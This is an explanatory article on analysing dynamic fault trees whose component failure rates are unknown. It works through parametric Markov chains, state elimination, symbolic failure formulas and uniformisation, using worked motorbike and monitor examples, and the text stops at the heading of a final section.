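# Dynamic fault trees with unknown failure rates: parametric Markov chains, sensitivity and uncertainty

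## What is a dynamic fault tree, and why are its failure rates uncertain?

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to make a whole system fail. Engineers use fault trees to judge the safety of nuclear power plants, aircraft and cars, usually by calculating how likely the system is to fail within a given time. A dynamic fault tree also represents the order in which components fail, the use of spare parts, and failures that trigger other failures. The calculation needs a failure rate for every component, which is the chance per unit of time that a working component fails. For many components nobody knows this rate well, and research now addresses what an analyst can still work out when some rates are unknown or known only roughly.

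*Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) traces the ordinary, static fault tree to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to study a ballistic missile. *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1992) added the dynamic elements because static trees could not adequately model computers that switch to spares during flight. The research page *Dynamic fault trees* lists more recent applications to vehicle guidance at BMW, train routes through German railway stations, and parts of a nuclear power plant.

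### Gates, spares and order

The leaves of the tree are basic events, each representing the failure of one component. Gates join them. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, and an OR gate fails when at least one has. A voting gate fails once a set number of its inputs have failed. For example, a two-out-of-three gate models a computer that can lose one of its three memory units but not two. The gate at the top represents the failure of the system.

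The introductory example for Storm, a program that analyses dynamic fault trees, is a motorbike with one spare wheel that fits front or rear. The bike is out of action once any two of its three wheels have failed. Modelling this with a two-out-of-three gate is slightly inaccurate, because the spare hardly wears while it is on the luggage rack. Its failure rate depends on whether another wheel has already failed, and a static tree cannot represent that dependence.

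A spare gate has a primary component and one or more replacements, and it fails when the component in use has failed and no replacement is left. Two gates can share a spare, as the front and rear wheels do here, but only the first gate to claim it can use it. Each spare has a dormancy factor between 0 and 1, and the analyst multiplies the spare's failure rate by this factor while it is unused. Dugan and colleagues call a spare cold if it cannot fail while waiting (factor 0), hot if it fails at the same rate as when in use (factor 1), and warm in between. In Storm's example, the two mounted wheels have a failure rate of 0.5 each, and the spare has a rate of 1.0 and a dormancy factor of 0.1, so it fails at rate 0.1 while it is on the rack.

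The priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. For example, suppose a monitor shuts a machine down safely when a certain component breaks. The system fails if the monitor breaks first, unnoticed, and the component breaks later. If they break in the opposite order, the machine has already been shut down safely by the time the monitor breaks. Dugan and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a switch brings a standby unit into service. The standby is useless if the switch fails before the standby has taken over, but a later switch failure does no harm.

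A functional dependency links a trigger to other components, all of which fail when the trigger does. For example, when a network element fails, the processors attached to it are lost too, even if they still work. Dugan and colleagues compared layouts of a computer with sixteen processors, four of them spares, attached to four network elements. With the same component failure rates, the computer was at least five times as likely to fail during a ten-hour mission when the spares were spread over all four network elements as when they were all on one. The main reason was that two network element failures were enough to stop the computer in the spread-out layout.

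The last element, the sequence enforcer, prevents events from happening in certain orders. For example, a crack has to form before it can grow, so the model should never contain a state in which the crack has grown but not formed. The sequence enforcer is easy to confuse with the priority-AND gate, which allows events to happen in any order but fails only if they happen in one particular order.

Some corner cases remain ambiguous, such as which of two mounted wheels gets the spare if one trigger disables both at the same instant. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that different tools resolve such ties differently, and so can give different results for the same tree.

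### Why exponential lifetimes give a Markov chain

Dugan and colleagues assumed that each component has a constant failure rate. A component with failure rate λ then has an exponentially distributed lifetime with mean 1/λ, and the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a wheel that has run for a year without failing is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one.

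That is hard to believe for tyres, but it makes the mathematics far easier. Since the ages of the parts do not matter, the future depends only on the system's present state: what has failed, in what order where the order counts, and which spares are in use. The system can then be modelled as a continuous-time Markov chain, a process that jumps at random moments between a finite number of states, with no memory of how long it has been in any of them. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, define the chain by giving each state an exit rate, which governs how long the system stays there, and a set of probabilities for where it goes next. For simple failures, both can be calculated from the rates in the tree. The exit rate is the sum of the rates of all the failures that can happen in that state, and the probability that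 a particular failure comes next is its rate divided by that sum.

The motorbike example is small enough to calculate by hand. When all three wheels are working, the possible failures have rates 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so the exit rate is their sum, 1.1.

- With probability 1.0/1.1 a mounted wheel goes first. The rider fits the spare, which now fails at its full rate of 1.0, and the bike runs on two wheels with a combined rate of 1.5.
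- With probability 0.1/1.1 the spare goes first, on its rack. That leaves the two original wheels, with a combined rate of 1.0.

In both cases the next failure is the end. Adding up the average stays gives

1/1.1 + (1.0/1.1) × (1/1.5) + (0.1/1.1) × (1/1.0) ≈ 1.606

and Storm prints the same figure. With a cold spare it would be 1.667, and with a hot one 1.333.

Few trees are this small. Storm's chain for the motorbike has ten states because it tracks the front and rear separately and distinguishes several ways of having failed. Storm's second example, a textbook computer system with twelve basic events, has a chain with 1,426 states. Drawing a tree is practical because the engineer can describe the system compactly and let the software build the chain.

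The Markov analysis requires constant failure rates. *DFT Input formats* lists Weibull and log-normal lifetimes, which can represent ageing, among the distributions Storm can read, but the Markov analysis does not support them.

### Three things to calculate

The number 1.606 is the mean time to failure, the expected time until the system fails. It says little about the first hour or the first year, so engineers often ask for the unreliability F(t), the probability that the system has failed by a deadline t. At t = 1 the motorbike still has all its wheels with probability 33.3%, is running on the spare with probability 27.4%, and has lost only the spare with probability 3.5%. The remaining 35.8% is the unreliability. (Reliability is properly the complement, 1 − F(t), but usage is loose: Storm's documentation presents this very figure as the "reliability".)

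The third measure is the eventual failure probability, with no deadline. For the motorbike it is 1, because wheels keep failing until none are left to fit. For a tree with a priority-AND gate it can be lower. In *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016) analyse such a gate with a rate of 1 for the left input and 2 for the right. Suppose the left input is the monitor, with rate μ, and the right input is the component it supervises, with rate α. The monitor fails first with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and the system is then certain to fail eventually. Otherwise the component fails first, the monitor catches it, and the gate can never fail again. Volk and colleagues call that state fail-safe.

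A system that may never fail has no finite mean time to failure. A suggested alternative is to report the mean over only the cases in which the system fails, which here is 1/3 + 1/2, or about 0.83.

In this tree, raising the component's failure rate from 2 to 8 lowers the eventual failure probability from one third to one ninth, because a worse component is more likely to break while the monitor still works. Priority-AND gates can thus let a less reliable part make the system more reliable, which is impossible in a static tree built from AND, OR and voting gates. An analyst who is unsure of a rate in a tree with priority-AND gates therefore cannot simply enter a pessimistic value and assume the result is a safe estimate.

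### Chance and ignorance

So far, we have taken the failure rates as given. The 35.8% for the motorbike reflects only chance, because someone who knew all three rates exactly still could not say when a wheel will fail. Not knowing the rates adds a different kind of uncertainty. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) gives the usual definitions. Aleatory uncertainty comes from random variation in the thing itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge of it. Epistemic uncertainty can concern a quantity that does not vary, such as a constant failure rate. More data will narrow down the rate, but it will not make the time of failure any less random.

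The lecture notes *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* separate the randomness of failure from uncertainty about the failure rate. The chance model e^(−λt) gives the probability that a component with rate λ survives to time t, and a probability distribution for λ expresses how plausible each value is. Averaging over that distribution is legitimate for a single prediction, but it can hide how much the outcome depends on the unknown rate. Suppose a component's rate is either 0.01 or 1, and both look equally likely. Its chance of failing by time 1 is then either about 1% or about 63%, with an average of 32%. If someone buys a hundred components that all share this unknown rate, either about one or about 63 of them will fail by time 1, and a result near 32 is very unlikely.

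The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the model. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that the failure rate of a piece of equipment depends on its design, construction, environment and how people use it. An analyst who lumps together wheels from smooth and rough roads will treat the difference between them as chance, whereas recording the type of road would let the analyst learn from that difference.

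### Where the rates come from

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to count failures and divide by the hours of operation. This works well for parts that fail often, but hardly works for the parts that matter most, because they rarely fail. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which stays above 5% until λ reaches about 3/T. A record of T hours without a failure therefore cannot rule out rates much below 3/T. According to Ghadhab and colleagues, the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard allows at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour. Supporting a rate that low by failure-free testing alone would take some 300 million hours, or 34 years with a thousand units running at once. Tests under extra heat or load are faster, but someone then has to convert the results to normal use.

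A quicker way to get failure rates is to look them up in a handbook. The best known is MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook for electronic parts. It gives a base rate for each type of part, which the engineer multiplies by factors for quality, temperature, environment and so on. Its compilers got these numbers by fitting curves to records of past failures. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) describes the handbook's problems. The 1965 edition gave a single rate for a broad class of integrated circuits. When engineers extended the handbook's model for a small memory chip to one sixteen times as large, it predicted 13 seconds between failures, and the critique considers the 1979 edition's fix for memory chips inadequate. The handbook was last revised in 1995, before some parts now in common use existed. It also assigns constant failure rates to things that wear out, and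 later handbooks based on it do the same for solder joints.

Peter and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such handbooks, updated or not. Their centre has long pressed for a change of direction, so they are not neutral, and the 13-second figure came from one bad extrapolation. The complaint about age is harder to answer. Yet The Aerospace Corporation's *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates* (2025), written for space electronics, still covers MIL-HDBK-217 among its sources of rates. People presumably keep using it because they need some number for a project and have nothing better.

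When neither records nor handbooks give a failure rate, analysts ask experts. Experts disagree, and they may answer in words such as "low" or "medium", which somebody must then turn into numbers. In *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) give conflicting expert opinions and the lack of reliable data as the two reasons why exact inputs may be unrealistic. Volk and colleagues write that the assumption that an analyst knows all the rates in a dynamic tree "rarely holds" in practice. Copying rates from published trees does not help much either. Dugan and colleagues chose theirs for illustration, and Ghadhab and colleagues warn readers not to infer anything about BMW's actual systems from their figures.

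The effect of a poor estimate depends on the tree. We may want to know which rate matters most, which values are acceptable, and how uncertain the result is. In the motorbike example, doubling the spare's rate cuts the mean time to failure from 1.61 to 1.33, while doubling the rate of the two mounted wheels cuts it to 0.98, so a tester with a limited budget should start with the mounted wheels. If the owner requires a mean of at least 1.5 and the other rates stay fixed, the spare's rate can be at most about 1.27. If the spare's rate is known only to lie between 0.1 and 10, the mean time to failure lies between 1.05 and 2.65, so a hundredfold range in the rate changes the result by a factor of only about 2.5.

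## How does a tree with unknown rates become a formula?

Each figure for the motorbike came from solving the chain with one set of numbers, and changing a rate meant solving it again. That works for a few guesses, but we can't try every value an unknown rate might have. Instead, we can keep the unknown rates as letters throughout the calculation and get a formula into which we can substitute any numbers.

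### Letters in place of numbers

The monitor example is about the smallest tree worth turning into a formula. As before, the system fails only if the monitor (failure rate μ) breaks before the component it watches (failure rate α), but now both rates are unknown.

The first job is to build the chain. Volk and colleagues record in each state whether every node of the tree is operational, failed, fail-safe or no longer relevant, and which part each spare gate is using. Their program starts with everything operational. It takes each component that could fail next, marks it as failed, works up the tree to find the gates that fail as a result, and works back down to cross out nodes that no longer affect the outcome. It then adds a transition to the resulting state and labels it with the component's failure rate. The size of the rate plays no part in any of this, so the label can just as well be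 a letter. The monitor example has four states:

- **Both working.** The monitor fails at rate μ and the component at rate α.
- **Monitor down.** The component still works, and fails at rate α.
- **Failed.** The component broke after the monitor.
- **Safe.** The component broke while the monitor still worked, so the system can never fail in this way.

This is a parametric Markov chain, a continuous-time Markov chain whose transition rates are polynomials in unknown parameters. The rates can be polynomials rather than only single parameters because a waiting spare fails at its dormancy factor times its normal rate, and because an analyst may want to specify that one part fails twice as fast as another. Volk and colleagues also allow a parameter for the probability that a trigger makes the part attached to it fail.

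The eventual failure probability follows as it did with numbers. From "both working", the monitor fails first with probability μ/(α + μ), and system failure is then only a matter of time. Therefore

eventual failure probability = μ/(α + μ)

With μ = 1 and α = 2 this is one third, as before. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so overestimating both tenfold does not change the result. The mean time to failure, counting only the cases in which the system fails, is 1/(α + μ) + 1/α, which the same error reduces to a tenth of its true value. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) calls such a map from parameter values to results a solution function.

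Instantiation replaces every letter with a number, which turns the parametric chain back into an ordinary one. In a chain that moves in discrete steps, the letters stand for probabilities, so a value such as 6/5 is not allowed. Rates can take any positive value, because dividing each rate by the total for its state gives probabilities that add up to 1. Zero needs separate treatment because a component with failure rate λ eventually fails with probability 1 for every positive λ, but with probability 0 if λ is zero, where the formula λ/λ is undefined.

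For this reason, *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) requires the parameter values to be graph-preserving, meaning that no transition appears or vanishes as the parameters vary. If a region (a box of parameter values) meets this condition, eventual failure is certain either for all its values or for none, so the analyst can check once whether a mean time to failure exists. If some values remove a transition, the analyst has to split the region. For example, two probabilities that each run from 0 to 1 inclusive form a square, which the paper splits into nine pieces: the four corners, the four edges and the interior. Each piece then gets its own chain, without the missing transitions.

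### One letter for two components

Two components can share a parameter. Suppose the motorbike's mounted wheels are of the same make, so that both fail at an unknown rate λ, while the spare fails at rate σ when in use and dσ on its rack. The hand calculation from before then becomes

mean time to failure = 1/(2λ + dσ) × [1 + 2λ/(λ + σ) + dσ/(2λ)]

and λ = 0.5, σ = 1 and d = 0.1 give 1.606 again.

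Using the same letter for both wheels' failure rates makes the chain smaller as well as the formula. If the wheels are interchangeable, a program can merge the state where the front wheel has failed with the state where the rear one has. Volk and colleagues exploit symmetries of this kind. If the wheels have separate letters, the program must keep the two states separate because the chain behaves differently from each.

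However, using one letter for both wheels assumes that they fail at the same rate, which rules out one wheel being much worse than the other. Using two letters allows combinations that may be absurd, such as a front wheel that wears out a hundred times as fast as an identical rear one. If two parts come off the same production line and nobody has tested either, one letter is usually closer to the truth, because whatever makes the first part's rate surprisingly high probably affects the second part too.

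### When one failure triggers several others

So far, each failure has had only one possible outcome in each state. Functional dependencies can change this. Suppose the monitor and the component share a power supply with failure rate β, and both fail when it does. The output of a priority-AND gate depends on which of them failed first, and the tree does not specify the order. If the monitor counts as first, the eventual failure probability is (μ + β)/(α + μ + β). If the component counts as first, it is μ/(α + μ + β). With μ = 1, α = 2 and β = 1, these probabilities are 50% and 25%.

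A model with open choices like this is a Markov automaton. It has the timed transitions of a Markov chain, plus states in which one of several things happens immediately, but the model gives no probabilities for which. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) compares how programs handle these choices. Galileo, an early program for dynamic fault trees, picks among the possible orders at random with equal probability, which produces an ordinary Markov chain. DFTCalc and Storm leave the choice open. Picking at random is convenient, but in the power supply example it would give 37.5%, a figure that depends on the unsupported assumption that the orders are equally likely. It would be better to find out what happens when the power fails and redraw the tree to match.

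Often the choice makes no difference. When one trigger disables both of the motorbike's mounted wheels, the bike fails whichever wheel gets the spare. Volk and colleagues look for dependencies whose order is irrelevant and explore only one order for them. Ghadhab and colleagues did the same for their vehicle guidance trees, after establishing that the order in which triggered parts failed did not affect their results. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives conditions that an analyst can check on the drawing of the tree: no basic event may belong to more than one spare gate, and nothing attached to a spare gate may be attached to a functional dependency. If one of that paper's repairable trees, where the behaviour of the priority-AND gate is fully specified, meets these conditions, every way of settling the remaining choices leads to the same probabilities.

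If the choice does matter, there is no single formula. An analyst can look for the worst case over all choices, but the worst choice may change with the parameters. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a piecewise function, with a separate formula for each part of the parameter space, and consider computing all the pieces exactly too computationally demanding in practice. Volk and colleagues therefore restrict their method to trees with no open choices left after simplification, which by their account covers the vast majority of dynamic trees in the literature.

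### Removing states one at a time

We could read off the answer in the monitor example, but larger chains need a procedure. The usual one is state elimination, which removes states one by one without changing the result. A system with one warm spare is enough to show how it works.

The main part has failure rate λ₁. The spare has rate λ₂ when in use and dλ₂ while waiting. As *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) sets out, such a system can fail in two ways: the main part fails and then the spare fails in use, or the spare fails while waiting and then the main part fails. (If a common trigger could disable both, they might also fail together, but here there is none.) The chain has three working states, and the average stay in each is 1 divided by its total rate:

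| State | Average stay | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Both working | 1/(λ₁ + dλ₂) | "On the spare" with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + dλ₂), otherwise "spare lost" |
| On the spare | 1/λ₂ | Failure |
| Spare lost | 1/λ₁ | Failure |

To eliminate "on the spare", we send its incoming transition straight to failure and credit the time spent there to the state before it. The system visits "on the spare" with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + dλ₂) and stays for 1/λ₂ on average, so the time attached to "both working" becomes

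1/(λ₁ + dλ₂) + λ₁/(λ₁ + dλ₂) × 1/λ₂

Eliminating "spare lost" in the same way adds dλ₂/(λ₁ + dλ₂) × 1/λ₁. Only "both working" is left, with a single transition to failure, and the time attached to it is the mean time to failure of the whole system. Over a common denominator it is

mean time to failure = (λ₁λ₂ + λ₁² + dλ₂²) / (λ₁λ₂(λ₁ + dλ₂))

For a cold spare (d = 0), the formula reduces to (λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁λ₂), or 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂, which is the average life of the main part plus that of the spare. Setting d = 0 removes a transition from the chain and so falls outside the graph-preserving values, but the formula still holds because the "both working" state has another way out, so nothing divides by zero. For a hot spare (d = 1), it gives 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ − 1/(λ₁ + λ₂), the usual result for two parts running side by side. For λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, the mean time to failure is 1.5 with a cold spare, 1.42 with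 a dormancy factor of 0.1, and 1.17 with a hot spare.

Fault trees without repair have chains that never return to an earlier state. If parts can be repaired, elimination needs one more rule. Suppose a technician repairs a broken monitor at rate ρ. Now "monitor down" leads to failure with probability α/(α + ρ) and back to "both working" with probability ρ/(α + ρ). Eliminating it leaves "both working" with a loop to itself, of probability μρ/((α + μ)(α + ρ)). Going round the loop delays the outcome but does not affect which outcome it is, so we delete the loop and divide the other probabilities by 1 minus the loop's probability. The probability of failure becomes

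μα/(α² + αμ + αρ) = μ/(α + μ + ρ)

With μ = 1 and α = 2, a repair rate of 10 cuts the eventual failure probability from 1/3 to 1/13.

All this is school algebra in another form. Let p be the probability of eventual failure from "both working" and q the probability from "monitor down". Then

p = μ/(α + μ) × q

q = α/(α + ρ) + ρ/(α + ρ) × p

and eliminating "monitor down" amounts to substituting the expression for q into the equation for p. With many states there are many such equations, and the systematic way of solving them is Gaussian elimination, done here with letters in the coefficients.

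Conrado Daws proposed state elimination for parametric chains in 2004. He borrowed it from formal language theory, according to *Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018), where the same steps turn an automaton into a regular expression (a compact description of all the strings it accepts). Daws treated the transition probabilities as letters of an alphabet, built the expression, and only then evaluated it as arithmetic. Ernst Moritz Hahn, Holger Hermanns and Lijun Zhang later worked directly with the fractions, simplifying them at each step, and extended the method to expected rewards. Expected time is the expected reward when each state's reward is the average stay in that state.

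### Why the answer is a fraction, and why it grows

Every formula so far has been a ratio of two polynomials because eliminating a state uses only addition, multiplication and division, and applying these to polynomials always gives such a ratio. Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein (2017) give a more exact argument in *Parametric Markov Chains*, using Cramer's rule, which expresses each unknown in a set of linear equations as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a sum of products of the coefficients, so if the coefficients are polynomials, the determinant is too. With n equations and coefficients of degree at most k, the numerator and denominator each have degree at most nk.

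In discrete-time chains, the divisions come from loops. Without loops, the solution function of such a chain is a polynomial, according to *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026). Fault trees give fractions even without loops, because turning rates into probabilities involves dividing by the total rate of each state.

How fast these fractions grow depends mainly on the number of parameters. Suppose a system fails only when all its components have failed, and each component has its own rate. With two components, the mean time to failure is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ − 1/(λ₁ + λ₂), which has three terms. With ten components it has 1,023 terms, one for every group of components that could still be working, and their common denominator is the product of 1,023 different sums of rates. If all ten components share one rate λ, the mean time to failure simplifies to about 2.93/λ.

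Jansen and colleagues give the general result that the time needed to compute the solution function is exponential in the number of parameters, but only polynomial in the number of states and in the degree of the polynomials on the transitions. Their example is a chain with n parameters whose solution function is the product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplying out this short product gives 2ⁿ terms, so no algorithm can write it quickly as a sum of terms.

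The fractions also grow far larger than the final answer if the program does not simplify them as it goes. In the repair example, α was a common factor of the numerator and denominator, so it cancelled. In a large chain, finding such factors after every step can take most of the computing time. Hutschenreiter and colleagues revived an old method, fraction-free elimination, that avoids this search. It keeps every coefficient a polynomial and, at each step, divides by a factthat the algebra guarantees is present. Over ten steps, this division limits the growth in degree to a factor of at most 11, whereas without it the degrees can double at each step and grow by a factor of 1,024.

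On a fully connected chain with six states and 42 parameters, fraction-free elimination took under four minutes, while both of Storm's existing methods exceeded the half-hour limit. With seven states, all the methods ran out of time. On a sparse chain with 2,928 equations and two parameters, state elimination took 5.5 seconds and the fraction-free program took 21 minutes, partly because this first version stored the equations in a way poorly suited to sparse chains. Fault trees produce sparse chains, since each state has at most one timed transition for each component that can still fail, so Storm's usual method is probably better for them.

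The order of elimination does not change the final function, but a bad order creates huge intermediate expressions. Finding the best order is intractable in general for the related problem of regular expressions, so programs use rules of thumb, such as eliminating states with few incoming transitions first.

Gainer and colleagues instead avoid multiplying out by storing the formula as an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions, multiplications and inversions in which any intermediate result can be reused. A product of n brackets is then stored as n brackets instead of 2ⁿ terms. In their case studies, this was often 20 to 120 times as fast as keeping simplified fractions. But a circuit can have millions of steps, too many for anyone to learn from reading it.

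The practical limits depend heavily on the model. Jansen and colleagues report computing a function with 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds for a circuit model with some 300,000 states, and one with about 7.5 million terms in about 400 seconds for a network with 200 parameters. There is less evidence for dynamic fault trees. Volk and colleagues needed five seconds for a standard textbook computer system, whose formula has more than 400 terms in the numerator. They left larger trees as an open problem because the parameters appear throughout the chain. Ten years later, Chi and colleagues still describe exact computation as computationally demanding. They propose solving the chain at sampled parameter values and fitting a simple polynomial to the results, which gives an approximation with a statistical guarantee.

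### What the formula is good for

The most obvious benefit of a formula is speed. Once the formula exists, trying another set of rates takes a fraction of a second. Gainer and colleagues point out that this time is about the same for any rates, whereas the usual numerical methods take longer for some values than for others. This makes it practical to plot a curve, test thousands of possible rates, or update a result while a system is running. For only a few sets of rates, though, solving the chain numerically is simpler and may well be faster overall.

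A formula also has exact derivatives, which show how the result responds to a small change in each rate. Differentiating the warm-spare formula with respect to the dormancy factor gives

−λ₁/(λ₁ + dλ₂)²

which is negative whatever the rates are. A spare that wears faster on the shelf therefore always shortens the system's expected life, and we can be sure of that without knowing a single failure rate. Trying out numbers could only have suggested it.

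Finally, a formula can go into a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of inequalities or proves that there are none. The monitor example doesn't need a solver, because the eventual failure probability is at most 1% exactly when α is at least 99 times μ. For larger trees, the formula greatly reduces the solver's work by leaving only the parameters as unknowns. Junges and colleagues show in their paper on parameter synthesis that without the formula, the solver would also have to handle one unknown for every state of the chain.

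Storm can do most of this for dynamic fault trees. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) report in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that the program needed no special code for trees with symbolic rates, because it translates them into parametric chains and then applies its general methods, such as state elimination. These methods cover the eventual failure probability and the mean time to failure, but not the probability of failing by a deadline, which involves exponential functions of the rates and is not a ratio of polynomials.

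## Why is the probability of failing by a deadline harder to express?

The eventual failure probability and the mean time to failure are ratios of polynomials in the rates, but the unreliability F(t), which safety standards often limit, is not. Volk and colleagues' original method for finding acceptable failure rates covered every measure on their list except the unreliability, which they left to future work. The measures it covered included the variance of the time to failure and the expected number of component failures before the system fails.

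### What the deadline changes

A single component with failure rate λ fails by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which cannot be written as a ratio of polynomials in λ. As λ grows, e^(−λt) shrinks faster than 1/λⁿ for every n, and a ratio of polynomials can do that only if it is zero everywhere. The component's mean time to failure is simply 1/λ, because integrating e^(−λt) over all time removes the exponential, which would remain if the integral stopped at a deadline.

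In the monitor example, the system fails by time t if the component (rate α) breaks at some moment s before t and the monitor (rate μ) has broken before s. The component breaks around time s with probability density αe^(−αs), and the monitor is already down by then with probability 1 − e^(−μs). Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to t gives

F(t) = 1 − e^(−αt) − (α/(α + μ)) × (1 − e^(−(α+μ)t))

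With α = 2, μ = 1 and t = 1, this probability is 0.231. As t grows, both exponentials approach zero and the formula approaches μ/(α + μ), the probability of eventual failure, which is one third here.

For short deadlines the formula simplifies in another way. Expanding the exponentials, the terms in t cancel and the first one left is

F(t) ≈ αμt²/2

The probability that both parts fail by time t is about αt × μt, and the monitor fails first in about half of those cases, so the probability of both failing in that order is about αμt²/2. This approximation is never too low, because αe^(−αs) is at most α and 1 − e^(−μs) is at most μs. At t = 0.1 it gives 0.0100, while the exact value is 0.0085. For parts that fail on average once in 100,000 hours and a ten-hour mission, the approximate and exact values are practically equal.

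The effect of an error in the rates also depends on the deadline. Overestimating both rates tenfold doesn't change the eventual failure probability, but it multiplies αμt²/2 by a hundred. The deadline can even reverse the direction of an effect. Raising the component's failure rate from 2 to 8 lowers the eventual failure probability and cuts F(1) from 23% to 11%, but it raises F(0.1) from 0.8% to 2.3%, because over such a short time the result depends mainly on whether the component breaks at all. A worse component that is harmless in the long run can therefore make failure more likely on a short mission.

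### Adding up exponentials

For a chain without repair, we can do for every state what we just did for the monitor. *Transient Solution of Acyclic Markov Chains* (Marie, Reibman and Trivedi, 1985) describes a program, ACE, that does this automatically. It sorts the states so that each comes after the states that lead to it. For each state, it then integrates over the possible arrival times, multiplying the chance of arriving at that moment by the chance of still being there at time t. The result is always a sum of exponentials whose exponents are exit rates multiplied by −t.

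The motorbike has three working states, with exit rates 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0, and its unreliability comes out as

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t) − 2.5e^(−1.1t) + 2.5e^(−1.5t)

which gives the familiar 35.8% at t = 1. We can keep the rates as letters too. With the mounted wheels' rate λ, the spare's rate σ and its dormancy factor d as before, the probability of riding on the spare at time t is

2λ/((1 − d)σ − λ) × (e^(−(2λ+dσ)t) − e^(−(λ+σ)t))

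The factor in front is a ratio of polynomials, as in the last section, and the exponents are sums of rates, so we can still differentiate or plot the formula.

The general formula fails when λ equals (1 − d)σ, because two exit rates coincide and the expression becomes zero divided by zero. The correct expression is then 2λt × e^(−(2λ+dσ)t), which has an extra factor of t. Marie and colleagues allow for such factors, but a program that has already fixed the general formula will lose accuracy when the rates come close to this point, because it divides one tiny difference by another. Very small probabilities also cause a loss of accuracy. If α and μ are both 10⁻⁸ per hour and the deadline is one hour, F(t) for the monitor example is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so subtracting the terms of the exact formula from 1 leaves only rounding error. The approximation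 αμt²/2 avoids this subtraction.

ACE needs little computation when the rates are numbers. Marie and colleagues count at most 1.5n(n + 1) arithmetic operations for a chain with n states, compared with about 20n³ multiplications for a typical differential equation solver. For the 1,426-state computer system in Storm's documentation, that would be about 3 million against 58 billion, although a solver that exploits the many zeros in such a chain's rate matrix would need far fewer. The algorithm is still in use, and *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) refers to it for explicit deadline probabilities in chains without loops.

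The sums grow quickly when they contain symbols instead of numbers. For the last section's system of ten components with separate rates, F(t) is a product of ten factors, which expands to 1,024 terms. The first version of ACE kept only t as a symbol, and the second, still unfinished in 1985, was meant to add a single rate.

Repair rules the method out almost entirely. Suppose a system needs one of two identical parts, each with failure rate λ, and a technician repairs a broken one at rate ρ. The exponents are then

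−(t/2) × (3λ + ρ ± √(λ² + 6λρ + ρ²))

and the square root appears because the chain can now go back and forth between two states. Longer loops lead to polynomials of higher degree, whose roots have no general formula from degree five upwards. Marie and colleagues left out chains with loops for this reason.

### Uniformisation

Most programs that compute F(t) numerically use uniformisation, also called Jensen's method or randomisation. It replaces a chain that waits for different lengths of time in different states with one that moves at the ticks of a single random clock. *Precise Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (Češka, Dannenberg and colleagues) gives the standard definition, which works as follows for the monitor example with α = 2 and μ = 1.

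1. Choose a clock rate q at least as high as the highest exit rate. "Both working" has exit rate 3 and "monitor down" has exit rate 2, so q = 3 will do.
2. Divide every transition rate by q to get the probability of making that transition at a tick. Whatever probability is left over is the chance of staying put. From "both working", the system goes to "monitor down" with probability 1/3 and to "safe" with probability 2/3. From "monitor down", it fails with probability 2/3 and stays with probability 1/3.
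3. Work out the probability of having failed after each number of ticks. It is 0 after one tick, 2/9 after two, 8/27 after three, and it creeps up towards 1/3.
4. Weight each of these by the probability of exactly that many ticks by time t. The number of ticks has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so i ticks have probability e^(−qt)(qt)^i/i!.
5. Add up the products, and stop when the remaining Poisson probabilities total less than the error one is willing to accept.

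Stopping the sum after eight ticks gives 0.230, and stopping after ten gives 0.231. The truncated sum is always slightly too low, and the error is at most the Poisson probability left out, which is 0.0003 after ten ticks. Since every term is positive, nothing cancels, and even tiny probabilities are computed accurately.

Now suppose that α and μ are unknown but we have an upper limit for each. We can fix q as a number at least as large as the sum of the two limits. The probability of having failed after two ticks is then αμ/q², and after three ticks it is

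(αμ/q²) × (3 − (2α + μ)/q)

Both are polynomials in the rates, and so is the truncated series for a fixed deadline. Uniformisation therefore gives a single expression, built with ordinary arithmetic, that we can evaluate for any rates below the limits. This is close to what state elimination gave for the eventual failure probability.

The polynomial is usually far too large to use. Each tick can raise its degree by the degree of the rates, so a thousand ticks can produce a polynomial of degree 1,000 even if every rate is a single parameter. Češka and colleagues consider it infeasible to find the highest and lowest values of such a polynomial directly. Region methods for deadlines compute bounds instead of writing out the polynomial. They include the program PRISM-PSY and the extension to Markov automata in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de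 Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026).

### A random deadline

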